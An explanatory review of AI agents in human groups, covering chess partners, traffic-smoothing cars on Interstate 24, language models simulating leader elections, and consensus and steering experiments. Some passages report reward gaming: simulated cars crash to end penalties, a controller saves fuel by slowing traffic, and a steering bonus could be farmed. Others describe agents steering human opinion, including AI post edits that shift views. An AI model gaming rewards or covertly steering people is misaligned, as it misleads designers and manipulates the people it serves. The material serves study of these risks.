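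In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 club members play hand and brain with Maia 1500, choosing before each move whether to be the hand or the brain. They played against programs rated close to their own level. They knew that their partner was an AI, but not which engine it was or how strong. In interviews, many said that naming the piece gave them more control than choosing the move. Players mostly stayed in the same role, and their moves were worse just after a switch. The study did not pair anyone with Leela or with any of the three agents designed for weak partners, so it cannot show whether such an agent would help a person more than an imitation agent does.

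Other tests with people have used human-like engines as opponents. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes an engine that matched the strength of online players to within 49 rating points on average, across ratings from 1000 to 2600. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that people asked for a rematch with a newer Maia slightly more often than with the original (41.2% compared with 40.3%). Neither result shows how well these engines would support a teammate.

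As with medical diagnosis, one can also ask whether the weak partner should be included. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) reserves the word "synergy" for pairs that beat both the program alone and the person alone. The teams in the tag-team experiment almost certainly lacked synergy, since Maia's moves hurt the team's position two to four times as much as its strong partner's moves did. The agents make the best of a weak partner they have to play with.

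Synergy is possible in simulation when the members are about equally strong. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) combined Maia with a weak version of Leela and added a "manager" program that chose between their moves when they disagreed. Against a conventional engine, Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela 0.35. The team scored up to 0.50 with a strong chess engine as the manager, and 0.54 with a manager trained only on the team's results. The strong engine evaluated each move as if an expert would continue the game, whereas the trained manager had learned which player's move to choose in which position. When the members were much less equal in strength, neither manager did better than the stronger member alone.

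### How far to move away from human play

Diplodocus and the chess agents both play worse by some standard in order to suit their partners, but for different reasons. A neighbour in Diplomacy has to recognise an offer of support and match it, so resembling people has value in itself. A tag-team partner in chess only needs a position it can handle. The chess agent Expector optimises the team's chance of winning, taking the partner's mistakes into account, and gets no reward for playing like a person. It is weaker when it plays alone, but this is a by-product that does not harm the team.

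This suggests that a penalty for unusual behaviour is most useful when the agent's model of humans is poor and mistakes are serious. With a perfect model, a best response would already follow every convention that affected the result, so a penalty could only lower the score. Real models are least reliable in situations that people seldom create, and the penalty keeps the agent away from those situations.

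The amount of human data needed for such a penalty varies widely. Cornelisse and colleagues, who used the same kind of penalty to train a self-driving car, found no clear reduction in collisions beyond 30 minutes of recordings. The car caused a collision in 1.4% of tests after training with 10 minutes of recordings, 0.7% with 30 minutes and 0.8% with 30 hours. It had learned to drive in simulation and needed the recordings only to learn which style of driving people expect. The Hanabi agent relied on hundreds of thousands of games, and its designers consider this the method's main limitation.

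Designers also have to decide how weak a partner to assume. In chess, the agents built for a stronger partner than they had beat Leela's team, while half of those built for a weaker one lost to it. Diplodocus plans for several kinds of player at once, so it doesn't rely on a single guess.

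## Highway traffic: a few automated cars that offset human driving

The Diplomacy agents did well by staying close to human habits, but on a crowded highway those habits are part of the problem. Drivers turn small changes in speed into stop-and-go waves, in which cars slow down or halt and then speed up again with no accident or roadworks ahead. The waves travel backwards through the traffic and waste fuel, because every car they reach has to brake and accelerate. A few automated cars that drive differently can weaken the waves for the drivers behind them.

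### How a small slowdown grows

Suppose one driver slows down slightly. The driver behind reacts a moment late, and by the time the two speeds match, the gap between them is too short. The second driver has to go slower than the first for a while to widen the gap. The third driver then faces a deeper slowdown than the second did, and a driver far enough back may have to stop.

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes experiments with 21 or 22 cars on a circular, single-lane track 260 metres around. In one experiment, a stop-and-go wave formed within 93 seconds, although nothing blocked the road. The researchers then had a single car drive in a way intended to damp the wave. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), fuel use fell by 43% and heavy braking by 98%, and the wave came back when that car returned to human driving. Damping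 the wave was easier than it would be on a highway because nobody could change lanes on the track.

To simulate human drivers, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, use a standard car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + max(0, vT + v × Δv / (2√(ab)))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the speed they would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap they want. The wanted gap is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance driven in a time gap T, and a margin that grows with Δv, how fast they are closing in on the car ahead. The numbers a and b describe how hard the driver accelerates and brakes, and δ sets how acceleration falls as v approaches v₀.

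For illustration, take v₀ = 35 m/s, T = 1 s, s₀ = 2 m, a = 1.3 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and δ = 4. A driver in steady traffic at 10 m/s then keeps a gap of about 12 m. If the car ahead suddenly slows to 8 m/s, the driver's desired gap jumps to 18 m and the driver brakes at 1.7 m/s². In the formula, small speed oscillations that repeat about every half minute grow by about 1.6% from each car to the next. After 24 cars they have grown by 46%, and after 100 cars they are nearly five times their original size.

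An automated car that follows this formula is an imitation agent, and it adds another 1.6% to the wave. If one car in 25 instead reduced the swing by 31%, it would cancel the growth over the 24 human drivers behind it. It could do this by keeping a larger gap and braking less when the car ahead slows, letting the gap shrink.

Jang and colleagues point out that human driving is a poor model to imitate in dense traffic. When members of the team tried imitation learning, they copied a traffic-smoothing controller instead of a human driver. The original controller had real-time information about the road ahead, while the copy received information only about itself and the car in front. In ten simulated scenarios, the original saved 16.6% of energy on average and the copy saved 14.5%.

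### Training for the fuel use of 25 cars

This work is part of CIRCLES, a project in which American universities and carmakers developed automated cars to smooth traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained one controller in a single-lane simulation. The first car replayed a real drive recorded on the highway. The automated car followed it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. The team set the simulated drivers' car-following formula so that waves grew whenever traffic moved slower than 18 m/s (about 40 mph).

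The controller receives the car's own speed, its speeds over the last half second, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. It also receives target speeds for its current position and for points 200 m, 500 m and 1 km ahead. A program called the Speed Planner calculates these targets from traffic data that are about three minutes old. The automated cars do not communicate with one another.

At each step, the controller chooses an acceleration and receives

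reward = −0.06 × F − 0.02 × (acceleration)² − 0.6 × G − 0.005 × (time gap)

F is the average rate of fuel use of the automated car and its 24 followers. G is 1 if the gap is outside the permitted range and 0 otherwise. The last term discourages wide gaps within that range, except at very short distances and very low speeds. Because wide gaps leave room for fewer cars, the gap terms stand in for a direct measure of traffic flow, which the reward does not include.

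Two safety rules override the controller. The car must brake if a cautious estimate of the time to collision falls to six seconds, which guarantees a gap of at least 30 m when both cars travel at 30 m/s. It must accelerate if the gap exceeds both 120 m and the distance the car travels in six seconds.

Lichtlé and colleagues tested the controller on six other recorded drives, each followed by 200 simulated cars, of which eight (4%) were automated. They compared the results with simulations of the same drives in which all 200 cars used the human model.

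| Recorded drive | Gain in miles per gallon, no lane changes | Gain with lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly free-flowing) | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| 6 (many waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% |

The paper's headline saving of over 15% applies to drives with many waves. The average over all six drives is 11.1% without lane changes and 9.2% with them. These figures are gains in distance per gallon, so a gain of 15.4% means 13.3% less fuel for the same trip.

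The comparison isolates the benefit of not copying people, since the only difference is how eight cars drive. But the human drivers in the test followed the same formula as those in training, so the controller was never tested on drivers with different habits.

### The road test of November 2022

From 14 to 18 November 2022, the project put up to 100 automated cars into morning rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24. Trained drivers steered, while software controlled speed. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the controller used in 97 of the cars, which differed from the one in the table above. That controller adjusted the speed and gap settings of the car's built-in cruise control instead of choosing the acceleration itself. It received a signal when there was a car within about 80 m ahead, but not that car's distance or speed. These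 limits allowed it to run on more types of car and rely on the manufacturer's safety systems. Jang and colleagues report that, in simulations, this controller improved miles per gallon by 9.1% in one congested scenario, again with 4% of cars automated.

Each morning, 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the road recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks. Jang and colleagues estimated each vehicle's fuel use from its type, speed and acceleration and the road's slope. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) describes a check of the project's energy models against a Toyota RAV4 on a test bench with rollers.

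The team could not observe the same traffic without the automated cars, and traffic differed too much between days for a simple comparison, so they compared vehicles by their distance from the nearest active automated car ahead. Over the last three days of the test, vehicles close behind one drove at steadier speeds and used less fuel per second than those further back. On the Friday, a measure of the combined spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic was 10.2 for vehicles within 300 m behind an automated car and 14.4 for those 300 m to 600 m behind.

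Weaker waves would produce this pattern, but congestion could produce some of it too. When traffic slows, cars bunch together, so more of them are close to an automated car. Vehicles near the automated cars were slower on average, which Jang and colleagues attribute to the automated cars opening gaps. Slower vehicles usually burn less fuel per second, but not necessarily less per mile. For example, a car that burns 10% less fuel per second while travelling 10% slower uses the same amount per mile.

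Comparisons between the days are weak. On the Tuesday, when bad weather kept the main fleet off the road, speeds clustered around 10 and 30 m/s, as they would in stop-and-go traffic. On the Friday, with 100 automated cars, the clusters were less distinct, but the weather could explain part of that difference. The three days of pooled data also include a Thursday when the Speed Planner's server responded slowly or not at all.

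Two other results from the test are consistent with this, though neither measures fuel savings. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single car with a hand-designed controller reduced speed oscillations in one of the highway's four lanes. The project page for *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* reports 8% lower traffic density overall and 52% lower density while congestion was forming at bottlenecks, but doesn't state the baseline.

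The road test shows that a large fleet can run such controllers in ordinary traffic, and it provides some evidence that they weaken waves. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and their analysis does not show whether the test met the project's goal of improving energy efficiency by at least 10%.

### Who pays for smoother traffic

Other drivers are more likely to cut in front of an automated car that leaves a wide gap. If a lane carries 2,000 cars an hour, each car that enters it delays the automated car and everyone behind it by about 1.8 seconds, so ten cut-ins delay them by 18 seconds. The drivers who cut in save time, as do those behind them in the lane they left, so much of the delay is offset by other drivers' gains.

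Cut-ins also use up the space that the automated car needs to absorb a wave. In simulations by Lichtlé and colleagues, lane changes halved the gain on drive 5 but increased it on drives 1 and 2. Lane changes also let more cars through, because people filled the gaps. On drive 6, the controller reduced the number of cars passing per hour by only 5% and raised miles per gallon by more than 15%.

Braking sharply every time another car cuts in would start another wave. Lee and colleagues therefore designed a rule for the version that controls acceleration directly. If a cut-in is safe, the car blends its new command with the previous one for a few seconds. In one real drive, a car cut in 65 m ahead, and the rule was active for 2.9 seconds and removed an unnecessary jolt. In the 97 cars with the cruise-control version, the manufacturer's system handled cut-ins.

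Delay depends on the kind of traffic. Jang and colleagues give these simulated results for the controller they used on the road, with two versions of the Speed Planner and 4% of cars automated:

| Simulated traffic | Fuel per mile | Average speed | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | −3% | +9% | +15% |
| Stop-and-go wave | −17% to −23% | −2% | +2% to +3% |
| Free flow | No change | No change | +2% |

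In the stop-and-go case, a 10-mile trip takes about 20 seconds longer. Nobody can overtake in a single-lane simulation, so the people behind the automated car lose time along with its occupants. On a real highway, the people behind can change lanes, while the occupants have to wait behind the gap their car leaves ahead. The occupants do save fuel. In simulations of an earlier version, the automated car's miles per gallon rose by 27%, compared with 23% for traffic as a whole. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) quotes a project member, Benjamin Seibold, who expected every vehicle on the road to benefit but did not expect congestion to disappear.

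People behind may still object to a car that leaves a long gap ahead, because they cannot see the wave it is preparing for. The reward discourages such gaps, and the team limited the speed setting after its own drivers complained about comfort. The setting had to stay between 20 and 73 mph, and could be at most 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. Lee and colleagues say these limits are for social acceptability as well as safety.

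*Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) argues that drivers are less likely to overtake an automated car that takes the traffic behind it into account, but its analysis covers only a single lane and so cannot test this. The simulated followers in CIRCLES also never became impatient. If real drivers do, and start tailgating or weaving between lanes, some of the predicted saving will disappear.

### Why fuel is easier to specify than a good decision

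Fuel use can be added up across drivers in a single unit, and a program can calculate it at every moment from speed, acceleration and slope. By contrast, checking the accuracy of a group's estimate requires the true answer, which may become known late or never. To measure fairness, somebody first has to decide whose losses matter and how much.

Jang and colleagues' first attempts to save fuel failed. They initially penalised only the automated car's own fuel use and acceleration, and simulated cars crashed because a crash ended the penalties. Penalising gaps outside the permitted range did not stop the crashes, and controllers that saved fuel for the automated car saved none for the traffic as a whole. Performance improved when the team counted the fuel used by the 24 following cars and made the controller plan further ahead. The crashes stopped, but the automated car now kept the widest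 gap allowed, so the team added the penalty for long time gaps.

The team also used a smoothed fuel model, in which a constant speed is most efficient, because a realistic model with gear shifts can make unsteady driving look more efficient for one particular car. In simulated free-flowing traffic, a controller trained for slow traffic cut fuel use by 25% to 29%, but it did so by reducing the average speed from 72 mph to 52 or 47 mph. The deployed system switched to a different controller above 60 mph.

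Designers could spot these mistakes because crashed cars and empty roads are easy to recognise. In the estimation example, however, an agent could improve the group's answer by displaying a number five times too far from the others' average, and designers could not detect this from the group's score alone.

Total fuel use can't be used to decide who should bear the burden of saving fuel. A gallon saved by a driver who cuts in counts the same as one saved by the person who let them in, and neither person's time is included. When the designers choose how heavily to penalise a long gap, they are also deciding how much delay to accept to save a gallon of fuel, which they can't work out from fuel measurements.

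## Language models that mirror or mask human bias

Anyone who puts a language model into a group takes over objectives that its developer chose for other purposes, whereas the engineers on Interstate 24 wrote the reward for their cars themselves. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual training sequence. Developers first train a base model to continue human text, which is behaviour cloning with the next word in place of the next action. They then fine-tune it on examples of good responses to instructions. Next, a separate reward model trained on people's rankings of answers scores the output, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many recent models are also trained with rewards for correct solutions. Developers call everything after the base model post-training.

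A base language model stays close to what people write, which is not always what they do. Post-training then improves its individual answers, as judged by raters or an answer key. Neither stage includes J, the result of the group that the model later joins. The finished model is therefore neither an imitation agent nor a group-optimised one, and it may reproduce one human bias and suppress another.

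On average, post-training makes models worse at predicting people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to what people did. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was small, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. However, a model with further training on human experiments became better at predicting people in new ones.

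The effect also depends on the task. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model in one-shot games, and about twice as often in choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves predictions towards how people are supposed to act. That works for simple choices but misses the retaliation and favours that build up over repeated play, which are common in groups that meet more than once.

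In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in one-off questions. Post-training improved models' predictions where most people gave the same answer and worsened them where people disagreed. The best of 45 models scored 40.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming every answer is equally popular and 100 is a perfect prediction.

### Electing a leader in Lost at Sea

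*To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulated groups make the same biased choice as real ones. In the study, 748 people played Lost at Sea, an exercise about surviving on a raft, in 187 groups of four. Each group had two men, and nearly all the other members were women. In 88 groups, members chose a name, picture and pronouns that the others could see. In the other 99, they appeared under neutral animal names such as Bear.

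Members first discussed which items would be most useful, such as a rope or a net. Each then rated their willingness to lead from 0 to 10, and the group voted between the two most willing. The leader answered five new questions, and the number of correct answers set the group's bonus. Everybody else answered the same questions, so the researchers could tell who would have been the best leader.

Men and women did about equally well, but men won 65% of the elections when identities were visible and 55% when they were hidden. With visible identities, the leader scored on average 14.5% lower than the group's best member. Of this loss, 5.0 points arose because the best member was not among the two members most willing to lead, and 9.5 points because the group voted for somebody else. Hiding identities cut the loss from voting to 4.2 points but did not reduce the loss from unwillingness.

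The team then simulated every participant with a language model. Each prompt contained the person's demographic details, survey answers and earlier simulated responses, plus a transcript of the real group's discussion. The simulated members rated their willingness, voted and answered the questions, but did not talk to one another.

| Group | Elected the same person as the real group | Leader's shortfall from the best member | Elections won by men |
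|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 14.5%, 10.7% | 65%, 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5%, 39.4% | 10.7%, 9.3% | 61%, 58% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 46.6%, 35.4% | 8.0%, 9.5% | 50%, 59% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.4%, 37.4% | 2.0%, 4.2% | 57%, 73% |

In each pair, the first figure is for visible identities and the second for hidden ones. Choosing at random would pick the same person 25% of the time.

Qian and colleagues call Gemini and GPT mirrors because they reproduced human choices, and Claude a mask because it hid the human bias. The mirror label fits Gemini best. GPT picked the same leader as the real group slightly more often than Gemini did, but it elected men exactly half the time, so it matched many individual choices without reproducing the overall preference for men. Claude masked the bias only in part. Its simulated men were more willing to lead than the other members, as real men were, and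 when identities were hidden it elected men more often than people did in either condition. Qian and colleagues suggest that Claude corrects for gender when it is visible and otherwise relies on cues such as confident wording, which are more common among men.

A fourth model, Gemma 3, neither mirrored nor masked human bias, but it was still biased. According to Qian and colleagues, its choices matched people's only weakly, yet its leaders fell 12.5% short of the best member when identities were visible. The gap between men and other members was also larger in the simulation than in reality. Simulated men answered an average of 4.23 of the five questions correctly and the other members 3.69, while the real scores were 3.21 and 3.14.

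### Did the masking model choose better leaders?

Much of the apparent good judgement in Claude's shortfall of 2% may come from how the study measures the best member. The study uses the simulated participants' own scores, and Claude's participants all scored about the same, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 correct answers, compared with about 0.9 for people. In 82 of the 88 groups with visible identities, a man and a non-male member tied for the top score, which happened in only 32 of the human groups.

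When scores are this close, even a carelessly chosen leader will score nearly as well as the best member. If four members score 3, 3, 3 and 2, a leader chosen at random scores on average 8% below the best. If they score 4, 3, 3 and 2, the average shortfall is 25%. Claude's participants also got fewer answers right than people did (about 2.8 compared with 3.2), so a leader close to the best of them was not necessarily a good one. Ties do not fully explain the small shortfall, since they were almost as common with hidden identities, where the shortfall was twice as large. A fairer test would use the score of the real person behind each elected participant.

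These were small models that the companies offered in 2025, so the labels say little about what the same companies sell now.

### A good stand-in or a good voter

An organisation might use simulated teams to test whether hiding names would help its real teams choose better leaders. Hiding identities reduced the shortfall by 3.8 points in the real groups and by 1.4 points in Gemini's simulated groups. If the organisation had used GPT or Claude to simulate people, it would have seen the shortfall grow and might have dropped a good idea. The changes in the simulated groups are small enough to be chance, but the models would still be a poor guide in that case, because a model with little bias to begin with cannot show how well a remedy for bias works.

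If the organisation instead gives a model a vote in a real team, a mirroring model is the worse choice because it adds another vote with the same bias. A masking model could offset that bias, but its designer did not tune it to find the best leader. In a team where nobody was biased, correcting for gender might lead it to pass over the best candidate. The organisation would have to measure the group's result with and without the model before relying on it to offset bias.

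One model can predict how a group will behave while another takes part in it. In the cooking game, the agent that played was trained with a separate model that imitated people. The same division would suit language models, where a base model or one fitted to data from human experiments could predict the group's behaviour and another model could take part. Using a single post-trained assistant for both is convenient, but it usually predicts people less well than its base model does, and Binz and colleagues found that this gap is wider in newer generations.

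### Matching the group without matching its members

A simulation may match a group's average behaviour without matching how its individual members behave. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, reran a large human experiment with language models. Players on a network repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect, and each choice applied to all their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, two defectors earned nothing, and when a defector faced a cooperator, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing.

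Nine models produced very different levels of cooperation. The team continued with the one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. On a regular grid, the average simulated player cooperated in 29% of rounds, compared with 37% in the human experiment. But the simulated players were much more alike, with a standard deviation of 7 points, compared with 17 among people.

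The simulated players also differed from humans in how they responded to one another. Among those on the grid who had just defected, neighbours' cooperation had the opposite effect to the one it had among humans. Replacing a fifth of the players with programs that chose at random brought the spread closer to the human one in most conditions, but did not correct how the simulated players responded to one another. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that none of the smaller models it tested consistently matched both how much people cooperated and how they reacted to a change of partners.

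These differences may not matter to a designer who only wants to forecast the average, but they do matter when the simulated people are used to train or test another agent. For example, a group in which everybody cooperates 40% of the time has the same average cooperation rate as one in which 40% of people always cooperate and the rest never do. But an agent that learns to seek out reliable partners gains a lot in the second group and nothing in the first.

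Giving the model more information about each person has not solved the problem. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that simulations built from a person's detailed earlier answers predicted new answers with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for simulations given only the person's demographics and 62.9% for random answers. Binz and colleagues likewise found that adding details such as age, education and diagnosis hardly changed how well models predicted individuals.

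Yet in Lost at Sea, the profiles seemed essential. Without them, Gemini's groups elected the same leader as the real group 33% of the time, GPT's 29% and Claude's 22%. The findings are compatible if a profile mainly gives the model a general type of person to simulate. That can be enough to reproduce how men and women tend to behave in an election, but not to predict what a particular person will do.

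### Guessing words in mixed groups

In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) put people and models in the same group, which the Lost at Sea simulations never did. Players in their game look for a hidden word such as "compass". After each guess, the player sees a score that rises with how close the guess is in meaning to the hidden word. A game has ten rounds of ten guesses, and each new player sees the best guess from the previous round.

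The team ran 200 games with people only, 200 with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash only, and 200 in which a person or the model was drawn at random for each round. People in the mixed games did not know that some hints came from a model. The main measure was the best score in each round, averaged over all rounds.

Mixed groups scored highest, with 87.8 points, and the model alone scored lowest, with 65.3. Human-only groups scored in between but caught up with the mixed groups in the last two rounds, so the mixed groups found good guesses sooner but did not end up with better ones. The mixed groups used about half as many rounds of human work as the human-only groups.

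People moved to new areas of meaning when the hint had a low score and stayed close to the hint when the score was high. The model stayed close in 99% of rounds, whatever the score, and often got stuck. Only 37% of the words in its games were distinct, compared with 58% in mixed games.

Li and colleagues conclude that both the people and the model adapted. In mixed games, the model scored higher and used more varied words than by itself. People also used more varied words than in human-only games, although their scores did not change significantly. But the model may not have changed its method. If it always guessed near the hint, better and more varied hints from people would have been enough to produce better and more varied guesses.

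The experiment offers some evidence on where the advantage came from:

- **Human-likeness** cannot explain it. A perfectly human-like agent would have turned the mixed groups into human-only groups, which scored lower.
- **Ability** explains only part of it. People were better at this game than the model, so adding them to a group of models should help. But that does not explain why replacing half of the people's rounds with a weaker player improved on people alone.
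- **Difference** remains the likeliest source, though not just any difference. Groups that mixed Gemini with GPT-5.1 scored 72.8, which was better than either model alone but recovered only about a third of the gain from adding people.

The pair of models is a weak test of whether diversity helps, because their games were no more varied than Gemini's alone. As Yasseri and colleagues point out, adding AI to a group does not necessarily make it more diverse. Making the model's choices more random produced somewhat more varied words but no better scores. People seem to have contributed a sense of when to abandon a poor hint. A model that had learned this skill might provide the same benefit without being human-like in any other way, but the team did not test one.

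### When agents change what a group agrees on

A different method helps a search because the group can keep the best guess and ignore the rest, but it is less obviously useful when members have to agree. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, members were paired at random and each wrote one sentence without seeing their partner's. The more similar the two sentences were, the more both earned. People knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many.

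The team varied the number of agents, all of which ran on the same Qwen model, and measured the average similarity of the members' final descriptions:

| Agents among the 24 members | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 0.751 |
| 8 | 0.534 |
| 12 | 0.594 |
| 18 | 0.725 |

Chen and colleagues describe three regimes, which depend on the number of agents. When there are only a few, the agents adapt to the people and help them to agree. With 8 or 12 agents, the group does not settle on one of two competing ways of describing the shape. With 18, the people adapt to the agents. The agents have an advantage because, before any communication, copies of one model already describe a shape in more similar terms than people do.

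The participant numbers imply only one group of 24 for each row, and every group saw the same shape. Groups can settle on different conventions by chance, and the statistical tests treat members of the same group as independent. The dip in the middle therefore needs to be replicated in many groups before anyone uses it to decide how many agents to add.

The content of the descriptions changed more strikingly. With 3 agents, descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while with 18 they listed triangles and squares. The average score for comparison with real things, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.05. People in the group with 18 agents were also less satisfied with the final description than those in the group with 3, although both groups reached about the same level of agreement. Only similarity earned money, so the reward did not reflect this loss.

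At first, people were less willing to adopt a partner's wording when they thought the partner was an AI, by about half a point on a five-point scale. They were more willing when the wording was close to what the rest of the group was using. With 18 agents, the group was mostly using the agents' wording, and people's reluctance disappeared.

Agreement increased when Chen and colleagues switched the 8 agents to a smaller, less capable model from the same family, with similarity rising from 0.534 to 0.725. They attribute this to the smaller model's less consistent wording, which left people free to converge among themselves. Agents that resembled people from the start might also have avoided the conflict, but the experiment did not include any.

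The team also changed the outcome by changing how stubborn the agents were. Prompts that told the 8 agents to keep their own wording lowered similarity by a further 10%, but gave the agents' ideas more influence over the final description. Prompts that told them to adopt their partners' wording reduced that influence without significantly changing similarity. Each of these tests again used one group. Still, a designer can set how readily the agents yield, even when people would not accept fewer agents or the model cannot be changed.

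## Agents that steer the group

An agent that sticks to its own behaviour can change what the people around it do. Most of the agents described so far adapt to people instead. The chess agents, for example, left a weak partner in positions it could handle. An agent that steers tries to get its partners to play better. This could improve the group's result further, but it also gives the agent power over how people behave.

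### Influence as part of the reward

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, trained such an agent for the cooking game, in teams of two and three and without human recordings. The training has three stages:

1. Train five simulated teams, with extra reward for influencing teammates and for differing from the other teams.
2. Train a network to recognise which of the five teams the last 20 steps of play resemble.
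3. Train the agent with partners from these teams, with a bonus when play comes to resemble that of a better team.

In the first stage, each cook receives

reward = task reward + 5 × influence + 0.01 × diversity

To calculate influence, the method picks out the action likely to change the kitchen most, judged by where the cooks and objects are and who is holding what. One network predicts the chance that a teammate will take that action within four steps, based on the current situation. A second network makes the same prediction but also receives the first cook's latest action as input. The cook's influence on that teammate is the second prediction minus the first, with negative values counted as zero. The method then averages influence over all teammates. Suppose a cook puts an onion on a counter. If this raises the predicted chance from 20% to 50% for one teammate and lowers it from 10%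 to 5% for another, the cook's influence is (0.30 + 0)/2 = 0.15. Real values were usually around 0.001, which is why influence is given a weight of 5.

The shared task reward gives little guidance when several cooks must pass an onion along before anyone scores. In one such kitchen, called Pipeline, three agents trained with a standard method scored 68% less than a simple hand-written passing routine. Average scores were 105 with no bonus, 48 with a bonus for handoffs and 156 with the influence reward. Sheng and Paleja report that agents with the handoff bonus could get stuck exchanging items without making soup.

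Influence does not always help a team, so the third stage ties it to results. Let p_m be the probability that current play resembles team m, and S_m that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1. The quality of play is Q = Σ p_m S_m, and the agent receives

reward = task reward + 0.5 × max(Q ten steps later − Q now, 0)

If play starts with a 30% resemblance to a team scoring 0.9 and a 70% resemblance to one scoring 0.4, and these shares then swap, Q rises from 0.55 to 0.75 and the bonus is 0.1. Because the bonus ignores declines, an agent could in principle earn it repeatedly by letting play get worse and then better, though the low weight limits this risk. The training partners follow fixed policies, so the agent learns to create situations in which they already play well and cannot learn to teach them anything.

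Thirty people then tested the agent. Ten played as its only partner, and the other 20 formed ten pairs that each played with it in a team of three. Nobody was allowed to talk. Everyone also played with two rival agents, MEP and GAMMA, which had trained with deliberately varied partners. The new agent scored significantly higher than both rivals in one of the three kitchens for each team size:

| Team and kitchen | New agent | MEP | GAMMA |
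|---|---|---|---|
| One person, Pipeline | 251 | 217 | 174 |
| Two people, Forced Coordination | 479 | 435 | 423 |

The comparison with GAMMA in Pipeline gave p = 0.0039. This is the smallest value the two-sided test can produce for ten people after correction, so all ten apparently scored higher with the new agent. But with two people, the agent had no significant advantage in Pipeline, although it had led there in simulation.

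The scores also do not show that the agent steered anyone, because a more skilful teammate would raise them too, and people did not play with a version of the agent trained without the steering bonus. In the teams of three, people trusted their human teammate more than any of the machines.

### The power of not yielding

In a discussion, an agent can steer simply by keeping its opinion. The standard model of this comes from Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, who published it in 1990. In each round, member i updates their opinion x_i as follows:

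x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

The stubbornness λ_i is the weight that member i gives to their first opinion. The weights w_ij, which add up to 1, divide the remaining weight among the members' current opinions.

Take an agent with λ = 1 and opinion a, and a person with λ = 0. The person gives a weight w, which is less than 1, to their own current opinion and 1 − w to the agent's. The agent stays at a, and the person's opinion x follows

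x(t+1) = w x(t) + (1 − w)a

Subtracting a from both sides gives x(t+1) − a = w(x(t) − a), and therefore

x(t) − a = wᵗ (x(0) − a)

Since w is less than 1, the gap shrinks to zero and the person ends up with the agent's opinion, whether or not it is right. For example, if the agent stays at 100, the person starts at 200 and w is 0.66, the person moves to 166 after one round, 144 after two and below 102 after ten. If the agent were as open to changing its opinion as the person, the two would meet at 150.

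Even slight stubbornness in people changes this result. Suppose nine people and one fixed agent all give equal weight to everyone's current opinion. If the people are fully open, their average m moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards the agent in each round and eventually reaches it. If they keep a weight of just 10% on their first opinions, whose average was m₀, they settle where

m = 0.1m₀ + 0.9(0.9m + 0.1a)

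which gives m = 0.53m₀ + 0.47a. If the agent then leaves, their average drifts back to m₀, whereas fully open people stay at a. Stubbornness therefore makes steering reversible, and an agent that persuaded people to let go of their first opinions would remove that protection. The typical sensitivity of 0.34 in the estimation experiments does not show which case applies, because people revised only once. They might have stopped there or moved another 34% in every round.

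An agent can have this power without belonging to the group. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked language models to improve people's social media posts without changing their meaning. The edits still shifted the opinions expressed, for example towards gun control and against atheism. If editing pulls every post a tenth of the way towards a favoured opinion ν, the equation for m is the same as above, with ν in place of a. Average opinion then moves 47% of the way to ν. In the team's own simulations on real social networks, small edits could also add up to much larger shifts, but no people read the edited posts.

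### Fixed agents in populations of language models

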